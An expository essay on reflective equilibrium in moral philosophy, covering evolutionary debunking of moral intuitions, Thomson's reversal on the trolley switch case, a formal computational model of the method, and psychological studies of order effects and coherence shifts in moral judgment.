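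Street concludes that we should give up realism but need not give up our moral judgments. If truths about value depend on our attitudes, it is unsurprising that the two are related. Richard Joyce makes a similar evolutionary argument but concludes that all our moral judgments are unjustified. Both arguments are forms of global debunking, though Street's applies only if realism is true. A realist can't escape her argument just by reflecting harder, because people can assess one value judgment only by relying on others, and natural selection has influenced those too. Even if a realist brought all of these judgments into equilibrium, they might still be far from the truth.

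Global debunking also threatens the judgments Singer wants to keep. He has a point about impartiality, since it is hard to see why natural selection would favour equal concern for everyone. But impartiality requires only that we give everyone's good equal weight. To decide what to do on the footbridge, we also need to know that death is bad for people, or that pain is. Those judgments have an obvious evolutionary explanation, since animals indifferent to pain and death would have been unlikely to survive. If such an explanation is enough to discredit a judgment, Singer loses his reason for preferring one death to five.

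Greene's argument has the same difficulty. He wrote that inclinations that arose as by-products of evolution are unlikely to match an independent moral truth, and Berker replies that this is just as much a problem for consequentialist inclinations. Even if we reached those by abstract reasoning, our ability to reason also evolved. To use the argument against deontological judgments alone, Singer and Greene would have to show that consequentialist judgments had to be true to help our ancestors reproduce, while deontological ones did not. Berker finds it far from clear how they could show this.

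### What realists say in reply

In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) defends the kind of account that Street considers poor science. He argues that the three main objections to a tracking relation between moral attitudes and moral facts all fail, so a realist can hold that evolution made us sensitive to moral facts. This would answer Street directly, but the realist still has to explain what this sensitivity adds to the simpler explanation about parents and children.

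*Darwin and moral realism* argues indirectly that Street's argument gives realists nothing new to worry about. It starts from a single claim about value, such as that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If the claim is true, evolution has led us to at least some true beliefs about value, because it gave us this one. If the claim is false, our judgments really are badly wrong, and a realist can accept the sceptical result without embarrassment.

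This doesn't tell us whether the claim is true, which is what we wanted to know, but it is hard to see how anyone could check the reliability of moral judgment without relying on some moral judgment. We also have to use our senses to check our eyesight, but we can test our eyes by touching things, and ethics has no obvious counterpart to this.

Another common reply is that Street's reasoning proves too much. As *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) presents it, the argument would also rule out realism about reasons for belief, because evolution shaped our judgments about those too. The claim that reasons depend on our attitudes is much stranger for reasons for belief than for reasons for action. Anyone who accepts the theory of evolution because of the fossils presumably thinks that the fossils are good evidence whatever our attitudes are.

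Street's defenders can answer that true beliefs about the world are useful in a way that true moral beliefs need not be. Someone who saw three wolves enter a cave and two come out was safer if he believed that one was still inside. This explains why selection might have given us reliable arithmetic, but it does not obviously explain how we know what we ought to believe. The realists' comparison with arithmetic therefore keeps some of its force, but it does not explain how we know moral truths.

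### Agreement between groups

Intuitions would also be less trustworthy if they varied with culture, sex or age. In 2001, Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported that students of East Asian and Western background disagreed about whether people in certain stories had knowledge. Later researchers mostly failed to reproduce the difference, and Joshua Knobe reviewed such studies and concluded that philosophical intuitions are surprisingly stable across demographic groups.

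Trolley cases show a similar pattern. In 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues published the answers of 70,000 people in 42 countries. Approval varied by country, but in every country people were most willing to turn the trolley onto a separate track, less willing to turn it onto a track that loops back, and least willing to push a stranger in front of it. But even professional philosophers give different answers depending on which case they read first.

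This agreement makes it harder to dismiss the footbridge intuition as a local prejudice, but it doesn't answer Singer, who points out that intuitions shared by everyone may show only that we have a common evolutionary history. If a single process gave all of us the same intuition, the 70,000 people who share it don't provide 70,000 independent pieces of evidence that it is correct.

### Which judgments lose weight

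Selective debunking works best when a person already accepts that the cause of her judgment is irrelevant. Singer observes that many people's views on suicide and voluntary euthanasia come from centuries of Christian teaching. If someone no longer accepts Christianity as a moral authority and can find no other support for her feeling that voluntary euthanasia is wrong, she has good reason to give that feeling less weight. A believer doesn't have this reason, because she thinks the feeling came from a reliable source.

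Singer also discusses a less straightforward case, a story by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. A brother and sister sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately say that this was wrong. They mention inbreeding or emotional harm, remember that the story rules these out, and often end by saying that they just know it's wrong. If Rawls's comparison with grammar is right, their inability to give a reason proves little. There is a stronger reason to doubt the intuition if the aversion to incest evolved because of the danger of inbreeding, since that danger is absent here. In that case, anyone who thinks the danger was the only thing wrong with incest should discount the intuition, but the evolutionary explanation gives no such reason to someone who thinks incest also damages families.

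We can test the footbridge intuition by replacing the push with a trapdoor that the bystander opens from far away. If a person condemns this as firmly as the push, physical contact doesn't explain his verdict, and Singer's argument doesn't undermine it. If he would open the trapdoor but not push, contact affects his verdict in a way he probably can't defend. At least one of his two verdicts must be wrong, but not necessarily the one about the push. A pilot who could bomb a group of people but could never stab them has learned that distance affects him, and few of us would advise him to trust his calmer response to bombing.

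None of this requires us to reject reflective equilibrium, as Singer does. *Intuitions and the Demands of Consequentialism* keeps the method but uses the same neuroscience to argue for a more modest role for intuitions. A person can treat the claim that physical contact is irrelevant as a considered judgment, compare it with his verdict on the push, and ask which he is less willing to give up. Street's argument doesn't help him choose, because if it succeeds against realism, it makes every moral judgment less credible on the realist's view, including both the principle of saving the most lives and the conviction that the stranger should be left alone.

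## How principles and judgments are adjusted, step by step

When two beliefs conflict, the one a person is less willing to give up can change as they consider other beliefs. For example, Judith Jarvis Thomson still held in "The Trolley Problem" (1985) that a bystander may turn the trolley onto one person to save five, but she concluded in "Turning the Trolley" (2008) that he may not. Rechnitzer (2022), in "Turning the trolley with reflective equilibrium", reconstructs the later article as eight rounds of adjustment, four to the judgments and four to the principles. Rechnitzer wants to give the method a worked example because philosophers who say they use it rarely show which belief they changed, when, or why. She doesn't claim that Thomson had the method in mind.

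### Thomson's reversal

In the reconstruction, Thomson starts with judgments about four cases. A judge must not frame an innocent person to stop rioters from killing five hostages. The driver of a runaway trolley must steer it away from five workmen and towards one. A bystander at a switch may do the same. A bystander on a footbridge must not push the stranger. She also holds the general judgment that duties not to interfere with people (negative duties) weigh more than duties to help them (positive duties). Her two principles are:

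- One must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone.
- One must not kill five people if one can kill one person instead.

The driver will kill somebody whichever way he steers, so the second principle applies to him. The judge and the bystander on the footbridge would only be letting five people die if they did nothing, so the first principle forbids them to kill. The same is true of the bystander at the switch, so the first principle forbids him to throw the switch, but Thomson thinks he may.

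Thomson could have rejected the principle, as she did in 1985, but she no longer found the earlier solutions satisfactory, and without this principle she could not explain her judgments about the judge and the footbridge. She could also have removed the conflict by giving up her judgment about the switch, but Rechnitzer argues that she was not yet entitled to do this. The judgment was one of only five, she felt sure of it, and she believed that most people agreed. It was also unclear whether the bystander at the switch is more like the bystander on the footbridge, who must not kill, or like the driver, who must. The principle groups him with the bystander on the footbridge, but it might have fitted the other cases by accident.

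Thomson looked for more cases instead. In one, the bystander can also send the trolley down a third track, where he himself is standing. She judges that he need not sacrifice himself, but that if he doesn't, he must let the five die, because turning the trolley onto the workman would make someone else die for the bystander's good deed. She compares this to stealing money to give to Oxfam when you could have given your own.

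She then returns to the original case, in which the bystander can't sacrifice himself, and asks what he would have done if he could. If he would have refused, Thomson thinks he cannot "decently regard himself as entitled" to sacrifice the workman. If he would have agreed, he still can't demand the same of the workman, who has no duty to be so generous and hasn't consented to die. Since the bystander may let the five die, that is what he should do. Every bystander either would or would not have sacrificed himself, so it seems that no bystander may turn the trolley.

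By now, the original judgment conflicts with Thomson's verdicts on two versions of the same case as well as with her principle. Rechnitzer thinks this is enough to justify giving it up. Thomson might still have the intuition that the bystander may throw the switch, but she no longer accepts it as a judgment.

### Whether the reversal was justified

Robert Shaver rejects both halves of the argument. In *Thomson's Trolley Switch* (2011), he agrees that we may think badly of a bystander who would not have sacrificed himself, but denies that this makes it wrong for the bystander to turn the trolley. Suppose I could save five people by giving someone a blackened toenail, and I would have refused to suffer one myself. I am in no position to ask this of anyone, but I should still do it, because five lives matter more than a toenail. Similarly, a president who once dodged the draft may lack the standing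 to send others to war, but whether he ought to introduce a draft depends on the reasons for and against it.

Shaver objects to the other half by pointing out that people who approve of turning the trolley have known all along that the workman doesn't consent, but think it is worse to let five people die. If Thomson's argument from consent works, she could have used it at the start, without the third track or any question about what the bystander would have done.

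Shaver's first objection seems right, since a person's failings rarely settle what he ought to do. His second is also a problem for Rechnitzer's defence. She treats the verdict on the generous bystander as an independently credible judgment that Thomson found she already held, and she assumes that Thomson's intuitions about the cases are about equally strong. But Thomson had no immediate answer about the generous bystander and had to argue for one. If that verdict is a conclusion from Thomson's other beliefs, it shouldn't count as separate evidence against the judgment about the switch.

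Rechnitzer herself stops short of saying that Thomson reached reflective equilibrium. She adds a last step of her own, in which she reduces most of the principles to one, that a negative duty outweighs a positive duty when they conflict. This leaves three principles in all, and they fit every remaining judgment. She then checks the result against six conditions:

1. The principles and judgments are consistent, and the principles support the judgments.
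2. The final judgments respect the earlier ones, so that there is a plausible argument for each change.
3. At least some of the final judgments have credibility of their own.
4. The principles have theoretical virtues, such as simplicity and broad scope.
5. Background theories support the whole position.
6. The position is at least as plausible as the available alternatives.

Thomson's position meets the first four conditions fairly well, although the new principle is simpler partly because it is vaguer. It is easier to tell whether someone has killed one person to save five than whether one duty "outweighs" another. The position fails the last two conditions because Thomson uses no background theory to defend the distinction between killing and letting die, on which nearly all of her position depends, and doesn't develop a rival set of principles. She had reached a point where no further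 change looked like an obvious improvement, but in Rechnitzer's view she had not yet justified her new verdict.

### A model with a score

Rechnitzer says other considerations came to outweigh the judgment about the switch, but she has no measure of how much weight is enough. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) had already built a model in which every such choice depends on a number, so a computer can carry out the whole process.

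The model begins with a sentence pool, a fixed list of the sentences relevant to a topic and their negations. The modellers also fix in advance which sentences follow from which. A commitment is a sentence the person currently accepts. She can accept a sentence, accept its negation or take no view. She never accepts both, but her commitments may conflict in less obvious ways. A theory is a set of sentences that can all be true together. Its members are its principles, and its content is everything that follows from them.

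Three scores determine how good a combination of commitments and theory is. Each has a maximum of 1.

**Account** measures how closely the theory's content matches the person's commitments. The computer goes through the sentences one by one, treating each sentence and its negation as a pair. It adds a penalty of 1 if the theory contradicts a commitment, 1 if the theory fails to imply a commitment, and 0.3 if the theory implies something on which she has no view. If D is the total penalty and N is the number of pairs, then:

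Account = 1 − (D ÷ N)²

The penalty of 0.3 gives her a reason to accept what her theory implies. Squaring makes each further mismatch lower the account score by more than the last. With ten pairs, the first full mismatch lowers it by 0.01, the second by 0.03 and the third by 0.05.

**Faithfulness** measures how close her current commitments are to the ones she started with. The formula is the same, but D now counts the initial commitments she has reversed or dropped. Adding new commitments does not increase D.

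**Systematicity** rewards theories that use few principles to imply a lot:

Systematicity = 1 − ((number of principles − 1) ÷ number of sentences in the content)²

A theory with a single principle scores 1. A theory that needs five principles to imply seven sentences scores 1 − (4 ÷ 7)², or about 0.67. A theory with no principles scores 0.

The overall score, Z, is a weighted sum:

Z = (a × account) + (s × systematicity) + (f × faithfulness)

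The weights a, s and f can't be negative and must add up to 1. They determine how trade-offs are made. A simpler theory usually fits fewer commitments, and a better fit often means giving up something the person believed at the start.

The process then runs as follows:

1. Start with the person's initial commitments and any theory at all.
2. Hold the commitments fixed and choose the theory that gives the highest Z.
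3. Hold that theory fixed and choose the commitments that give the highest Z.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither changes anything.

If several options tie for the highest score, the computer keeps the current one if it is among them and otherwise picks at random.

This process has to stop. The current theory or set of commitments is always one of the options and is kept in a tie, so any change must raise Z. The person therefore can't return to an earlier combination, which would have a lower score. A finite pool allows only finitely many combinations, so she eventually runs out of improvements and reaches a fixed point, where another round of adjustment changes nothing.

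Beisbart and colleagues call the best available combination of theory and commitments a global optimum. A fixed point need not be one, because the process changes only the theory or the commitments at each step, and sometimes a person could do better only by changing both together. Beisbart and colleagues reserve the term "full" reflective equilibrium for a global optimum in which the theory implies all of the person's commitments and nothing else.

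### Seven sentences

The paper illustrates the model with seven sentences, s1 to s7. Sentence s1 implies s3, s4 and s5, and implies that s6 is false. Sentence s2 implies s5, s6 and s7, and implies that s4 is false. We can think of s1 and s2 as rival general principles and the other five as verdicts on cases, although the model treats all seven alike. The two principles can't both be true, because they have opposite implications for s4 and s6.

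In what the paper calls case C, a person accepts all five verdicts and has no view on s1 or s2. The weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. She could adopt her five verdicts as her theory, which would fit them almost perfectly, but with five principles Z would be only 0.818. The best choices use two principles. The computer picks s2 and s3, which tie with s1 and s7, and the process continues like this:

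| Step | Change | Z afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Her theory becomes s2 and s3 | 0.970 |
| 2 | She accepts s2 and rejects s1 and s4, so that her commitments match the theory | 0.987 |
| 3 | She removes s3 from the theory, leaving s2 alone | 0.991 |
| 4 | She drops her commitment to s3 | 0.992 |
| 5 and 6 | Nothing changes | 0.992 |

She adopts s3 as a principle and removes it two steps later, although nothing new counts against it, because the formula for account squares the total penalty. At step 1, the theory already contradicts her commitment to s4 and implies two things on which she has no view, for a total penalty of 1.6. Leaving out s3 would raise this to 2.6 and lower Z by 0.35 × (2.6² − 1.6²) ÷ 49, or about 0.030. Including s3 as a second principle reduces systematicity, which lowers Z by only 0.55 × 1 ÷ 49, or about 0.011, so she includes it.

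By step 3, she has changed her commitments to match the theory exactly. Removing s3 now raises the penalty from 0 to 1, a loss of 0.35 × 1 ÷ 49, or about 0.007. Having a second principle still means a loss of 0.011, so she removes s3.

Her theory then no longer implies s3, although she still accepts it. Dropping s3 regains the 0.007 in account. It also loses 0.10 × (2² − 1²) ÷ 49, or about 0.006, in faithfulness, because s3 is the second initial commitment she has abandoned, after s4. The gain exceeds the loss by about 0.001, so she drops s3. With weights of 0.12 for faithfulness and 0.53 for systematicity, she would have kept it as a belief that her theory doesn't explain.

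The end state is a full equilibrium, with one principle that implies exactly what she accepts. A random choice at step 1 partly determined this result. If the computer had picked s1 and s7, she would have ended up accepting s4 and rejecting s6.

I hesitate to call every step an improvement in her moral views. She reverses her view of s4 because her theory contradicts it. Nothing she accepts counts against s3, and she gives it up only because it has no connection with s2. If s3 were the judgment that torture is wrong, she would need a better reason to give it up.

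### How often the process succeeds

To see whether such results were typical, Beisbart and colleagues ran 500 simulations with the same seven sentences and weights but random initial commitments. In 95 per cent of them, the fixed point was a global optimum, and 75 per cent of those optima were full equilibria. In another 500 runs, they kept the initial commitments from their four worked examples and varied the weights at random. The figures fell to 88 and 65 per cent.

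The second percentage in each pair applies only to the runs that reached a global optimum. Multiplying the two shows that about 71 per cent of runs in the first set and 57 per cent in the second reached full equilibrium. DebateLab@KIT, one of the research groups behind the paper, concludes in its short summary, *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, that step-by-step adjustment is likely to lead to full equilibrium, and that this justifies the method as a means to that end. The figures support this for the seven sentences, but all 1,000 runs used the same pattern of implications among those sentences.

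In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested the model on many randomly generated patterns, using four variants of the rules. Some variants search every possible theory and set of commitments at each step, as the original does. Others change at most one sentence per step, which is closer to what a person could manage. Some variants square the penalties, while others add the same penalty for each mismatch.

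Fixed points were usually global optima when the computer searched every option. This was less common when it changed one sentence at a time, and became rarer still as the pool grew. According to the report's closing chapter, *Summary*, full equilibria made up a rather low share of both fixed points and global optima, although the share was acceptable for some combinations of weights. All the variants did well at removing inconsistencies and avoiding new ones. Freivogel and Cacean found no variant that was best overall, and they declined to draw a general conclusion about the model's performance because the results depended so much on the weights, the size of the pool and the starting point.

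They also found that without squared penalties, whichever of account and faithfulness has the larger weight always gets a perfect score in the best combinations. If that is account, the theory matches the commitments exactly. If it is faithfulness, the person never gives up any of her initial commitments. This makes sense because each time she sides with the theory over an initial commitment, account rises by a fixed amount and faithfulness falls by a fixed amount. With squared penalties, each concession lowers faithfulness more than the one before, so she can give up a few initial commitments and keep the rest. Even without squaring, the exact weights generally still affect which theory and commitments she ends up with.

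Freivogel and Cacean also found that the measure of systematicity gives the maximum score to any theory with one principle, even if that principle implies nothing beyond itself. A theory containing only a verdict on a single case therefore counts as just as systematic as one containing only a sweeping moral principle. They considered several replacements for the measure, but none met all six of their criteria.

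Nobody knows how the model would behave on a problem of realistic size. The simulations used pools of 12 to 18 sentences, while Rechnitzer's reconstruction of Thomson has 25 even without counting negations. Since Thomson could accept, reject or take no view on each sentence, a computer checking every option would have to compare 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, sets of commitments at each step. A person can consider only a handful of sets, and the variants of the model that come closest to doing the same are the ones that did worse as the pool grew.

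### What the model leaves out

The original model does not represent degrees of confidence. The person in case C might be certain of s3 and only lean towards s5, but the model would count the two equally. Beisbart and colleagues say that giving commitments different weights would be straightforward, and that they left this out to keep the model simple. With weights, a firm conviction like the one about torture could survive even if no principle explained it.

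Choosing the weights for the three scores is harder. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method itself requires particular weights, whether the weights vary with the topic, or whether each person chooses her own. But they point out that if people choose for themselves, the method gives little specific advice and may look arbitrary. The choice also affects familiar disputes about reflective equilibrium. For example, Richard Brandt's complaint that the method is too conservative is more plausible the more weight faithfulness has.

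The model also leaves out the argument that Rechnitzer thought Thomson needed before she could change her mind. Suppose a theory fits six of a person's seven commitments but contradicts the seventh, which she has held from the start. Reversing that commitment gains 0.35 ÷ 49 in account and loses 0.10 ÷ 49 in faithfulness, so with these weights she reverses it immediately. Rechnitzer thought Thomson couldn't give up her judgment about the switch merely because it was the only one that didn't fit. Thomson also had to explain why the bystander was more like the man on the footbridge than like the driver.

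Thomson found her explanation by inventing a case. In the model, every sentence is in the pool from the start, so a person can change her mind about a case but can't think of a new one. To simulate Thomson's reversal, someone would have to supply the third track in advance, along with the question of what the bystander would have done if he could have sacrificed himself.

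## How people revise principles when they meet counterexamples

Thomson had worked on the trolley problem for decades before an argument changed her mind about the switch case. Most people who meet a counterexample have much less thought and argument to draw on. Psychologists have studied how people treat a principle when a case conflicts with it, and whether philosophers do this better than others.

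### One case against one principle

Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, tested people's agreement with the principle that when lives are at stake, one should use "whatever means necessary" to save as many as possible. Most people agree with this principle, often strongly, but nearly everyone also condemns the surgeon in the transplant case. The researchers predicted that people who had just judged that case would agree less with the principle.

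The first experiment had 195 participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each person judged six short stories. One group read the transplant case last. The control group read a story about incest instead, and their last story had nothing to do with morality. Everyone then used a slider to show how far they agreed with six statements, beginning with the principle. The slider's position was recorded as a number from 0 to 100, but participants saw no numbers, which made it hard to remember their answers and repeat them later. About six hours afterwards, 67 people returned to rate the principle again without rereading the transplant case.

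People who had read the transplant case agreed less with the principle. Among those who came back, the gap between the groups was 0.79 standard deviations at first and 0.59 after six hours. A standard deviation measures how widely the ratings are spread, and by convention a gap of 0.5 is medium and one of 0.8 is large. The transplant group's own ratings didn't reliably change over the six hours.

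A second experiment, with a final sample of 117 people, gave the same result. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one from the control group would have the higher immediate rating about 82 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. This time, some participants rated the principle only after the delay, so nobody had drawn their attention to it while the transplant case was fresh in their minds, and for them the figure was 67 per cent. Horne and colleagues infer that people revise such beliefs spontaneously, though this part of the result is based on only 53 people.

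About two-thirds of the participants in each experiment never came back. The researchers found no reliable difference between how these participants and those who returned had rated the principle. A greater limitation is that nobody rated the principle before reading the stories, so the experiments compare two groups and don't track how any one person's view changed. Six hours is long enough for a passing emotion to fade, but too short to show much about what people would think a month later.

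It is also unclear what the participants revised. Someone who would have put the slider at 85 and now puts it at 60 may have become less sure of the principle, replaced it with one that forbids killing, or noticed for the first time what "whatever means necessary" covers. Horne and colleagues concede that some people may not have had killing in mind when they read the statement, but think the mention of life and death makes this less likely.

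Research on language makes this last possibility more plausible. Lerner (2013) points out that people often endorse false universal claims, such as "All ducks lay eggs", even though male ducks don't. If people agree with "always save the most lives" in the same loose way, the transplant case may only correct an overstatement. Lerner uses this tendency to argue against favouring general principles by default when they conflict with judgments about cases. The argument has some force when someone has simply agreed with a sentence on a screen, but less against a utilitarian who has already thought about the surgeon and kept her principle.

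Horne and colleagues contrast their result with confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to explain away the rest. For example, people on both sides of the death penalty debate have become more extreme in their views after reading the same mixed evidence. In the transplant case, people have no outside evidence to dismiss, because both conflicting beliefs are their own. But the researchers acknowledge that someone with a strong conviction, especially one he has defended in public, might deny that his principle applies to the case.

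### Changing the order of the cases

The participants in these experiments were not philosophers, and some philosophers have argued that untrained people's responses provide little evidence about experts' intuitions. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls this argument the expertise defence and notes that researchers can test it fairly easily by giving philosophers the same cases.

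Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, did this by changing the order in which people read moral cases. The order affected the judgments of professional philosophers about as much as those of two comparison groups. In a follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated two trolley cases from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral. One was the switch case. In the other, the agent either pushed a hiker off a footbridge or pulled a lever that dropped someone through a trapdoor. The average ratings were:

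| Action | When people read it first | When people read it second |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing the hiker | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Opening the trapdoor | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Throwing the switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |

People who read the switch case first rated throwing the switch as slightly good on average, while those who had already considered the push or the trapdoor rated it as slightly bad. The difference was 0.62 standard deviations, compared with 0.18 for the push case and 0.31 for the trapdoor case.

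The trapdoor case also helps show how much physical contact affects people's verdicts. Across both orders, average ratings were 5.3 for the push, 4.5 for the trapdoor and 3.7 for the switch, so removing the contact closed about half of the gap between the push and the switch.

The order of the cases also changed how people compared them. When the switch came first, 24 per cent gave the push and the switch the same rating, compared with 45 per cent when the push came first. Since the researchers assigned the order at random, at least about a fifth of these participants would probably have compared the cases differently if they had read them in the other order.

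Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of their participants to think about arguments on both sides and about other versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for the others. They were more likely to rate the two cases differently, but the order of the cases influenced them just as much.

Many of the philosophers had thought about trolley cases long before they took part, which weakens the possible objection that two minutes was too short for anyone to really use reflective equilibrium. The order effect was no smaller among the 40 per cent who said they already had a stable opinion, or among the 20 per cent who claimed expertise on the topic. Among professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated the cases equally rose from 26 to 56 per cent when the switch case came second,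 compared with a rise from 42 to 52 per cent among the other philosophers. The comparison included only 99 specialists, so the larger effect may be due to chance, but there is no sign that specialising in ethics helped.

The same study found that wording also affected philosophers' choices. In one problem, a disease threatens 800 people, and the choice is between saving 200 for certain and taking a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. A second version describes the same options by how many people will die. The study also used a similar problem about a nuclear accident. On whichever problem they read first, 32 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble when the options mentioned lives saved, and 79 per cent chose it when the options mentioned deaths.

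David Mandel has suggested that the effect of wording on people's answers could be rational if they take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200". Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then affect people's second answers in the same way as their first. Instead, people's second answers moved towards the answers typical of the wording they had read first.

### Why the switch moves more than the push

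Some of this may be an attempt to be consistent. Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar have described a form of moral reasoning in which people compare two cases directly, without needing a general principle, and try to judge them alike unless they can find a relevant difference. Someone who has just condemned pushing one person to his death to save five may see that flipping the switch also kills one to save five, and condemn that too.

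But consistency alone doesn't explain why the influence is so uneven. A person who approves of throwing the switch has just as much reason to approve of the push afterwards, yet most people condemn the push and accept that they have judged the two cases differently.

Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014), in *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*, ran five experiments on when a judgment about one dilemma influences the next, using dilemmas from several domains, and a sixth on how people represent the action they are judging. The paper attributes the uneven influence to each dilemma's causal structure and "default evaluation", roughly the verdict people give when they consider the dilemma on its own. In trolley cases, reading about the push might call attention to a causal path from the agent's action to someone's death. People would then notice the same kind of path in the switch case. Reading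 about the switch first would call attention to steering a threat away from five people, and nothing in the footbridge case corresponds to that.

Thomson gave up her judgment that a bystander may throw the switch after imagining one who could send the trolley towards himself. Ezio Di Nucci, commenting on a blog post by Schwitzgebel, reported that he had tried these two cases on people in both orders, and that the intuition that the bystander may throw the switch disappeared when they read the self-sacrifice version first. The loss of that intuition is therefore weak evidence for Thomson's conclusion, since people can lose it just by reading the cases in a different order. This doesn't refute her, because her new case may have drawn attention to something that matters.

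### From unstable judgments to principles

An order effect is a more serious problem if it spreads from judgments to principles. In their 2012 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants who had read all the cases about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good outcome is worse than harming someone as a foreseen side effect. The doctrine is the standard explanation of why one may throw the switch but not push the man.

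Schwitzgebel's (2012) blog post *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* reports that 62 per cent of philosophers who read the switch case first endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46 per cent of those who read the push case first. The researchers also varied the order of a pair of cases about moral luck, such as whether a drunk driver is more to blame if he happens to kill someone. When both pairs came in the order that encourages people to see a difference between the cases, 70 per cent of philosophers endorsed double effect, compared with 28 per cent when both pairs were reversed. Among people with a doctorate in philosophy and a specialisation or competence in ethics, the figures were 62 and 29 per cent.

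Schwitzgebel concludes that some philosophers reach their verdicts under influences they don't notice and then choose principles to rationalise those verdicts. Jeremy Pierce objected in a comment that this treats the proper way to do ethics as a fallacy. He argued that philosophers who start from cases are supposed to look for a principle that explains their judgments, so they will choose a different principle if their judgments differ. Schwitzgebel answered that he was worried about where the judgments came from. If they depend on something the philosopher herself would call irrelevant, a principle chosen to fit them will depend on it too.

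Goodman and Rawls would have seen nothing wrong with choosing the doctrine of double effect because it fits one's verdicts about cases. But the philosophers who were asked about the doctrine had all read the same cases by then, so those who endorsed it had no more evidence for it than those who didn't.

The effect of case order on principles is much less well established than its effect on judgments. In the 2015 study, 59 per cent of philosophers endorsed double effect after reading the switch case first and 62 per cent after the other order, a small difference opposite to the theory's prediction. Schwitzgebel and Cushman note that only 66 philosophers unfamiliar with the earlier research took the version most like the original study, too few for a fair comparison. Non-philosophers were slightly more likely to endorse the doctrine when the push or trapdoor case came first, which also contradicts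 the theory, and the researchers have no explanation for this.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the choice of cases could affect which principles people accept. Among non-philosophers, 60 per cent of those who read the push case endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 50 per cent of those who read the trapdoor case. The doctrine applies equally to both cases, since both use someone's death as a means, but the push feels worse because it involves physical contact. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that people wanted to explain the larger difference between the push and the switch, and accepted a principle about means because it was available. If so, a feature of a case that is irrelevant to a principle can make the principle more attractive. Philosophers showed the same pattern, at 63 compared with 57 per cent, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

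### How beliefs drift towards a verdict

A decision can also change many beliefs at once. Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, gave college students a complicated legal case with arguments and analogies on both sides. The students rated how far they agreed with each argument before they saw the case and again after reaching a verdict. Their ratings moved toward agreement with the verdict, which psychologists call a coherence shift.

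The researchers also varied a piece of information that favoured one side. Simon (2004) recounts that this led more students to decide for that side, as expected, but also changed their views on all the other points in dispute, including those that had little or nothing to do with the new information. The students reported high confidence in their verdicts even though the case was difficult and ambiguous.

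Holyoak and Simon explain these revisions by constraint satisfaction. In models of this kind, beliefs form a network. Beliefs that support each other tend to gain or lose strength together, while strengthening one belief weakens those that conflict with it. Each belief keeps affecting the beliefs linked to it until the network settles.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. A juror has to decide whether a defendant is guilty. A number from −1 to 1 represents how far she accepts each claim, with 0 meaning that she is undecided. She starts with 0.4 for "the witness is reliable", 0.1 for "the defendant had a motive" and 0.4 for "the alibi is sound". The witness and the motive count towards guilt, and the alibi counts against it. To get the strength of a guilty verdict, we take half of the total:

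(0.4 + 0.1 − 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.05

The verdict then affects the claims. We add half of its strength to the starting values for the witness and the motive, and subtract half from the alibi's starting value. This gives 0.425, 0.125 and 0.375, which raises the verdict to 0.0875. Repeating the two steps eventually produces the numbers in the middle column below. The last column comes from the same calculation, except that the juror starts by slightly doubting the motive.

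| Claim | Final value if motive starts at 0.1 | Final value if motive starts at −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The witness is reliable | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| The defendant had a motive | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| The alibi is sound | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| The defendant is guilty | 0.2 | −0.2 |

The juror starts out trusting the witness and the alibi equally. She ends up trusting one more than the other, and which one depends on a small difference in her view of the motive.

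This isn't always a mistake. If the defendant is probably guilty, his alibi is more likely to be false, so evidence about his motive bears on the alibi too. It is harder to defend Holyoak and Simon's students this way, because many of the points they changed their minds about had so little to do with the new information. People may also count the same evidence twice. The juror may cite the reliable witness as a reason for her verdict, having forgotten that she trusts the witness more because of the verdict.

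Holyoak and Derek Powell have since used the idea of coherence-based reasoning to explain ordinary moral judgment. In *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning* (2023), Simon and Read include it in a general account of bias.

### Using the method with these tendencies in mind

A coherence shift resembles reflective equilibrium in many ways. This suggests that people can use the method, since they seem to do something like it without instruction. But it also makes the feeling that everything fits weak evidence of careful reasoning. Holyoak and Simon's students felt sure of their verdicts after a process that had changed their views on loosely related questions.

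Someone using reflective equilibrium can write down how confident she is in each judgment before she looks for a principle, much as Holyoak and Simon had their students rate the arguments in advance. If a judgment later seems stronger, she can ask whether she has learned anything new about it or only found a principle that it fits. She can also reconsider the first case after reading the last, and try the cases in another order. A verdict that changes with the order deserves less weight until she finds a reason to prefer one answer.

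By that standard, she should usually trust her verdict on the push more than her verdict on the switch, since the push verdict changes less. But its stability is only a reason to give it more weight relative to the switch verdict. If Singer is right that the aversion to pushing people is an evolved response to close-range violence, we would expect the aversion to be both stable and mistaken.

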